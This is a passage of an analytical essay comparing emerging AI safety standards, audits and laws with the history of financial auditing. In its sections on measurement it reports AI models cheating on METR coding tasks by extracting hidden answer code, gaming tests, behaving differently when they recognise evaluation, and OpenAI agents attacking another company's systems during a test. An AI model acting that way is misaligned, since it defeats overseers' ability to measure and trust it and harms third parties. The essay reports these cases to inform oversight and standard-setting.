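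Insurers could push companies towards a standard without any law. In 1894 property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test equipment. Trout and colleagues trace how a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs went from a UL investigation in 1995 to a UL standard in 1996 and a requirement in the US National Electrical Code in 1999. They want insurers to do the same for AI agents by treating certification as a sign that a company is worth insuring.

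UL issued its first standard for products with built-in AI, UL 3115, in March 2026. *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* (Brady, 2026) reported that two products had passed, an energy management system for data centres and a smart-building platform. The standard evaluates whether a product is safe, robust, well governed and under human control. This approach suits a device with a known purpose, but insurers would find it harder to apply to a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things. The worst outcomes from such a model might also exceed what any insurer could pay.

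### Who would audit the auditors?

No state licenses AI auditors the way it licenses CPAs. Accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify against ISO 42001, and AIUC approves auditors for its own standard. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI. Individuals would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialisms such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under an accredited auditor. They suggest recruiting academics because there are too few trained auditors.

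They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write baseline standards for audits, subject to a government's approval, and inspect auditors' work. It could also fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To reduce the risk of capture, a significant share of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members. Until a legislature creates such a body, they want donors, insurers and AI companies to pay for public reports on audit quality, including how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If Mock and Turner's experiments are any guide, the first reports may show that auditors often disagree.

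Liability is another difficulty, because a small audit firm could face a lawsuit far larger than its fee and might refuse the riskiest clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm. They are right to be cautious, because the threat of lawsuits also encouraged auditors of financial statements to write down what an audit required.

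On 14 July 2026, the chief executive of Google DeepMind proposed a different kind of body. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. It would work like this:

1. The body sets benchmarks that define a frontier model and updates them as AI improves.
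2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit each one for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

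The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers on the first tests, and later keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and most of its money would probably come from the industry. It could also encourage outside auditors to help with testing, and coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

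An executive might need both the body Hassabis proposes, which would test models, and the one Brundage and colleagues propose, which would supervise the people who audit companies. Hassabis's body would give the executive a test result for each released model, but he only wants developers to be "encouraged" to follow good practice on matters such as cybersecurity and staff vetting. The review would come before release, so it could also miss a powerful model that a developer uses only internally.

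Industry funding would not necessarily make the body weak, but it would matter whether the money came from a compulsory fee, like the PCAOB's, or depended on the industry's goodwill, like the Public Oversight Board's. Hassabis does not say whether a developer could refuse to pay.

Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, quickly backed the proposal. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from its first day to block a release, according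 to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Trout and colleagues discuss another option, in which a government licenses private organisations to audit AI products against their own standards. If a product passed, its developer would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The government could revoke the licence of a lax organisation.

| Function | US financial reporting, July 2002 | AI safety, 2026 |
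|---|---|---|
| Criteria for controls | The COSO framework, published ten years earlier | Several documents. The EU code covers severe risks but largely lets developers set the acceptable level |
| Method of examination | Common standards for auditing accounts, but little experience of reporting on controls outside banks | ISO rules for certifying management systems, and proposed assurance levels whose top two are out of reach |
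| Qualified examiners | CPAs, whom every state licensed | Accredited certifiers for ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, but no general qualification for auditing frontier developers |
| Body that revises and enforces | The FASB and the SEC, with the PCAOB about to start | The EU's AI Office for general-purpose models, and competing proposals in the United States |

The accountants' weakest point in 2002 was the method of examination, which made compliance more expensive for companies in the first years of section 404. AI safety is weak in all four areas, though less so in its criteria. AI safety today looks more like internal control did around 1980, after the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act but well before COSO.

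### Faster than accounting, by date of publication

AI standards have nevertheless appeared much faster than accounting's did. Accountants took 75 years to get from their first guidance on balance sheets, in 1917, to the COSO framework, and another 12 to get a standard for auditing internal control. For AI, the NIST framework and ISO 42001 both appeared in 2023. The EU code, ISO 42006, STAR for AI and AIUC-1 followed in 2025. The assurance levels, the prEN 18286 enquiry, UL 3115 and the Hassabis proposal date from the first seven months of 2026. It took about three and a half years to get from the first framework to a serious proposal for a standards body.

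AI standards are developing faster than accounting standards did, partly because AI specialists can copy attestation, licensing and independent oversight, which accountants had to invent. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a standard can be useful without suiting thousands of businesses. Customers and insurers are already asking for certificates, whereas few investors in 1917 expected an audit. NIST has also started publishing early "zero drafts" to speed up its work on AI standards.

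But companies may not accept a standard just because it has been published. Most ignored the COSO framework for its first ten years. The AI documents are newer and compete with each other, and some of the most detailed come from organisations that sell certificates of compliance. None has yet been tested in a bankruptcy, a criminal trial or a long dispute over its wording, and such tests gave GAAP and GAAS much of their meaning.

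AI also changes faster than accounting did. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, and that ISO will probably revise its AI standard about every five years. If that trend lasted five years, which is not a safe assumption, task length would double 15 times between editions, an increase of more than 30,000-fold. Between AIUC-1's quarterly revisions, it would grow by about 70 per cent. Quarterly revision keeps a detailed standard closer to the technology, but an executive who certifies in January and again in December may be signing against noticeably different rules. ISO 42001 avoids much of this by staying general, so a company can hold the certificate while its newest model has abilities that nobody has tested.

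## Can AI safety be measured consistently enough for a common standard?

Certifying a company's procedures doesn't settle how to measure its model's safety, which is the hardest part of a safety standard. Accountants have an easier job because most figures in a company's accounts describe transactions that have already happened, and conventions settle the doubtful cases. An executive who vouches for an AI model's safety is forecasting whether rare, severe events will happen, such as someone using the model to build a biological weapon. The forecast also goes out of date quickly as companies release new models. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026.

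### Forecasts in the accounts

But accounts contain forecasts too. Suppose customers owe a company $20 million across 10,000 customer accounts, and in each of the past five years about 2 per cent of such debts went unpaid. The company deducts $400,000 from this year's profit for bad debts that nobody can yet identify. It also estimates how long its machines will last and what its slow-selling products will sell for.

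The bad-debt forecast works because unpaid debts are common and the outcome is known within a year or so. An auditor can then compare the estimate with what customers paid, and object if the managers always guess low. Nobody has a record like that for catastrophes caused by AI, and testing can't easily replace it. If a model goes through *n* independent test runs without a serious failure, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. (At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*.) So 30,000 clean runs cannot rule out a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 serious failures if customers used the model 100 million times. This also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use.

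Accountants have also mostly kept rare, severe events out of the figures. Under a 1975 FASB standard, a company deducts a loss from a lawsuit only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. If the loss is only reasonably possible, a note to the accounts is enough. The same standard stopped insurers from setting aside profits for hurricanes that had not happened yet. Much of what an AI executive would certify also concerns rare, severe events.

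Smaller failures, such as a model cheating on a task or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, happen often enough to count. A standard could start with those, though nobody knows how well a low rate of small failures predicts the absence of large ones. Small failures are also hard to count consistently.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried in June to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). To estimate it, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so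 much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

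| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Suppose a test includes ten tasks that each take a person a full day. The model solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those attempts (three out of six), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore less than a day, exactly a day, or more than a day, depending on the rule for counting cheating.

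METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, the two ways of treating the investment credit changed a company's first-year profit by 12 per cent in the earlier example, and accountants argued about them for a decade.

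A standard would have to define cheating and specify how hard testers must look for it and how to score it. It would also have to fix the wording of the instructions, because METR thinks wording affects how often a model cheats. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants the work done properly, but it suits a safety regulator less well. It lowers the score of a model that breaks into a hidden test suite, even though breaking in shows an ability the regulator should worry about.

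### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

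ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions to fit in the model's working memory. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning turned off. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent at the maximum reasoning setting and 17.5 per cent at the low one.

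In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI recommends that testers use the same settings as its own products, which is reasonable but also raises its scores.

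The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to what customers get. A law might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 per cent on a test of dangerous abilities. If the harness affected that test as much as it affected ARC-AGI-3, the tester's choice of harness would decide whether Astra needed the safeguards. Such a test should probably use the strongest set-up available, because a criminal would use it.

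ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels. George May's committee relied on disclosure in much the same way in 1932. Readers can ignore labels, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, still a very large improvement.

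### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that check the model's fix. OpenAI released it in 2024, and AI developers widely used it to report progress in coding. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its safety framework, so errors in such a test can affect its judgement of how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, so correct fixes failed. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark.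 A model that had never seen the answers would therefore have struggled to score above 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

But the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. The problems came from public code that AI developers use for training. The flawed tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, and nobody could say what the scores would have been without either.

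OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Software agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249, so two careful checks of the same test differed by about a quarter. A standard would need an independent body to check the marking, keep some questions secret and retire a test once its answers leak.

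The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws.

### Danger levels that don't line up

That newer test was part of the evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which declared that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Experts had also used Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table paraphrases OpenAI's definition of "Critical", CB-1 as worded in *CB Threat Models*, and CB-2 as worded in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

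| Level | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, *or* plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets from a general goal | Nobody guiding it |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | What that person could do alone |
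| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon | A top expert |

These levels measure different things, so Critical can't be ranked against CB-2. The companies' ratings aren't comparable even for the same hazard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reached its "High" level for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. A government couldn't tell from these labels which model would be more useful to a terrorist. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's summary gives no level and reports no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

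The definitions also leave the company that wrote them to interpret words such as "many" and "significantly". According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic used to define CB-2 by the help a model gave to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but it refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, which sounds like a harder test to meet.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November models, accepted the decision that they had not reached CB-2 but asked what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both measurements were relevant, but Anthropic did not give a number for either that would put a model over the line.

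Even a numerical threshold can leave room for disagreement. Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate concerned a different internal model, but it is close enough to the threshold that reasonable people could disagree about whether it had been crossed. Anthropic had also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. Neither rating has a number attached, so an executive could honestly sign either one.

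### When the model recognises the test

A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises that it is being tested. This is a problem for measurement if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's newest rates of evaluation awareness. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state while it works, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

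OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six behaved worse in the test, though people usually worry that models will behave better when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

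The models' results on a test of whether they respected warnings depended on what they thought the test was for. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, and in 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that mistakes a real warning for a planted trick may ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, and its sample was small, with six models from one company.

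The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI counted what models wrote and Anthropic counted links between internal readings and choices. So evaluation awareness has no common measure either, and it is likely to get harder to prevent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

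Evaluation awareness makes a good score hard to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits better training, which may be right, but a model that recognised the trap would also score zero. thezvi describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning it. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

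Financial auditors have faced a version of this problem with clients such as Philip Musica. But an auditor who doubts a client can inspect the goods or ask people who have no reason to lie. AI testers have fewer ways to check a model independently, though they can read its internal state to some extent. They can also do things that no auditor can do to a client, such as running the same test thousands of times and changing one detail.

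A bigger difference is that an AI model could mislead both its developer and its auditor. In most accounting frauds, somebody at the company knows the figures are false, and certification is partly meant to make that person's bosses ask questions. If a model misled its developer, every employee could answer the chief executive honestly and the certificate could still be wrong.

### Agreeing on conventions first

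Accountants did not wait until they could measure everything. Nobody knows exactly how much value a machine loses each year, so a company might divide its cost by an assumed working life. AI testers could agree on conventions too, and some already exist, such as METR's rule on cheating. A first standard might require a developer to:

- publish its scores with cheating counted both as failure and as success;
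- name the harness and settings, and include the strongest set-up available;
- let an outside body check the marking and keep some of the questions secret;
- state which changes to the model cancel the result, as Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits.

Common tests across companies are already possible. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes how the start-up Gray Swan ran many companies' models through the same 25 scenarios to measure how often they gamed a test instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer can probably learn something useful from a gap that large, even if the lowest figures partly reflect models that recognised the test.

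Testers need to agree on what they are measuring before they can agree on how to measure it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying a measure or a threshold. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness means nothing until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and against which disturbances. The aspect that matters depends on the use. A filter that chooses videos for children should exclude some harmless ones to avoid showing a harmful one, while a shop might accept false alarms to catch more thieves. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards for shared terms and principles, and separate standards for each field. Separate standards are harder to write for a general-purpose model, which people use in many fields.

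Companies can also tailor their behaviour to a published convention, as Enron did when it built its deals around a 3 per cent threshold. An AI developer can fit its model to a published test by accident if the test questions end up in its training data.

Accounting conventions also have a safeguard that AI tests lack. They mostly affect which year profit is reported in, and total profit must eventually match the cash. Both treatments of the investment credit, for example, gave the same total profit. Safety scores have no such later check, so if every developer used the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake and might not find out until a model caused serious harm.

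## Which AI laws already impose duties ahead of the standards?

Legislators have imposed duties on frontier AI developers before testers have agreed on conventions. Since September 2025 the governors of California, New York and Illinois have signed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine the developers of such models. None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. California holds companies to their own published promises, New York lets a regulator write rules later, Illinois requires an outside audit, and the EU accepts a code of practice until standards arrive. None of them requires the head of a frontier developer to certify a model's safety. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a senior officer's signature.

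### California's published promises

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's default threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

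A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, such as its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of models it uses only internally. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company therefore has to explain what it does about standards, but it need not adopt any. If it wrote that it had studied ISO 42001 and found it no help in testing for cyberattacks, it would probably have satisfied that item. California State Assembly staff confirmed in their analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. In its findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act does more to make reporting mandatory than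 to make it standardized or objective.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. But each developer decides which test results indicate such a risk.

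The closest thing to a certification duty is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer's website says it tests every model for cyberattack ability before release. The policy team that wrote this believed it but never asked the engineers, who had skipped two models. The team's belief was honest but probably not reasonable, which would make the company liable. This resembles the 1933 Securities Act, under which an officer could escape liability by showing that he had investigated. By contrast, the criminal certification provision in section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies only to officers who knew that the report was wrong.

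The word "materially" also comes from securities law, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the reasonable investor. A fact about a model's knowledge of virology might be unimportant to a customer but very important to a biosecurity expert, and a court would have to decide whose perspective to use.

Only the company can be penalized, and only the state attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the Act but owe no penalty under it.

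Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is fair, but the Act does give whistleblowers some help. It protects employees who deal with critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. At least once a quarter, officers and directors must see those reports and the company's responses, except for reports that accuse them. This serves part of the purpose of disclosure controls under Sarbanes-Oxley, because a chief executive who receives the reports cannot easily claim not to have been told.

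*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own risk management and disclose how it works, while government checks their claims. One author has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so they have some stake in the law's success. Even so, the paper recommends that the state strengthen its means of evaluating developers.

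### New York's rule-writers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it within months to match California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

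| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
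| Who must sign | Nobody | Nobody | The lead auditor |

The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it *handles* the ten subjects, while California requires a developer to describe how it *approaches* them. This small difference in wording gives New York's attorney general a better case against a developer whose framework contains only generalities.

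New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. Large developers pay the office's costs in proportional shares, much as public companies pay for the PCAOB. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Unlike the SEC, which could leave the details of accounting rules to accountants, the office has no comparable profession to rely on, though it could draw on the EU code.

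Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement, but the only individuals it names are the company's major owners and three contacts, who receive the state's inquiries and do not vouch for anything. The department already requires personal signatures under its cybersecurity rules. Each year, a bank's or insurer's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement that the company materially complied or an admission that it did not. The office might try to extend that practice to AI, but the RAISE Act does not mention personal certification, and a developer could argue that the office's power over reporting does not include requiring it.

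### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It is the third law of its kind and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Act, annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

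Auditors must work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name an AI standard or a body that might write one. Accountants wrote generally accepted auditing standards for financial statements. The general standards still make sense at an AI company, but an auditor can't use them to decide how many attempts to get round a model's safeguards are enough. AI auditors will come from accounting, cybersecurity and research, so they will probably disagree more about what the Act's wording requires than auditors did in 1941, when the SEC first relied on unwritten standards.

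The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, and an explanation of any material deviation;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them real authority;
- the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest;
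- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The auditor mostly measures the developer against its own framework. If the developer promises that twenty biologists will test each model for two weeks before release, the auditor can ask for their names and notes, but a promise of "appropriate testing" leaves almost nothing to check. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones. Publication partly counters this, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks.

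The Illinois law sets no criteria for assessing internal controls. The SEC's first draft of the section 404 rules also lacked criteria, but AI has no equivalent of the COSO framework for Illinois to name. The legislature could still have listed tests for a suitable framework, as the SEC did, and left auditors to find one that passed.

The Act forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. It does not define a financial interest or mention consulting work, which earned Arthur Andersen more than the audit did at Enron. In 2026, METR investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and METR ran it on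 a model from the same family as one in the attack. Accepting free credits may compromise independence no more than working in the client's office does, but an Illinois auditor who accepted them could not be sure that a court would agree.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits protect real secrets, but they can leave the auditor without the working papers that others would normally use to check an audit's conclusions. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy, although another clause covers the possibility that they will hold the full one.

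The audit rules require only the lead auditor's signature, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs carelessly, though other laws, such as those on negligence or fraud, might still apply. Unlike section 404, the Act requires no statement from managers for the auditor to test, so the auditor's signature supports published documents that no one at the company has to vouch for.

### Registering auditors before there are audits

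Illinois developers will need auditors by 1 January 2028. By the same day, California's Government Operations Agency must decide what makes an AI auditor competent. Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as a law on registering AI auditors, creates a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets up the following process:

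1. The agency publishes criteria for designation, after considering existing standards from governments, auditing bodies, AI companies and others. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and safety experts, advise it.
2. An auditor applies, showing its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
3. Once designated, the organisation reports its standards and methods to the agency and the Legislature every year.
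4. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest, poor records or a lapse in cybersecurity.

No company has to hire one of these organisations, and failing to meet a standard under the Act does not by itself make anyone liable. If a company is sued over harm from its AI, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Simon court took much the same view of professional standards in 1969.

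Each applicant proposes its own methods, so two designated organisations could examine the same model and reach different results. The annual reports might be the most useful part of the law, because the agency could use them to compare methods, as analysts compared companies' accounts after 1935.

According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on California's AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards, and warned that a registry of auditors without them would lead to audits of uneven quality. Accounting's history supports her warning about quality but not her claim that the bill is premature. The states licensed accountants long before auditing standards existed, and the licensed profession later wrote them, though a licence did not guarantee a good audit in the meantime. A registry can help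 build a profession, but investors and the public should not treat a place on it as proof of a sound audit.

### Europe's stopgap

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

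Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist, but the article lets developers rely on the code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that has not signed the code, such as Meta, has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The SEC handled missing accounting rules similarly in 1938, by asking whether a company's method had "substantial authoritative support". Both arrangements let the regulator act before standards are ready and put most of the uncertainty on companies that choose an unusual method.

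The AI Act does require a signature, in its separate rules for high-risk uses. The provider must draw up a declaration that its system conforms to the law, listing the harmonised standards it relied on and the name and position of the person who signed. This signature is weaker than a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate because the person signs on behalf of the company, which takes responsibility. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, including this duty, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

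### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a letter in which a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Outside auditors can't assess a company against the framework while it remains unpublished.

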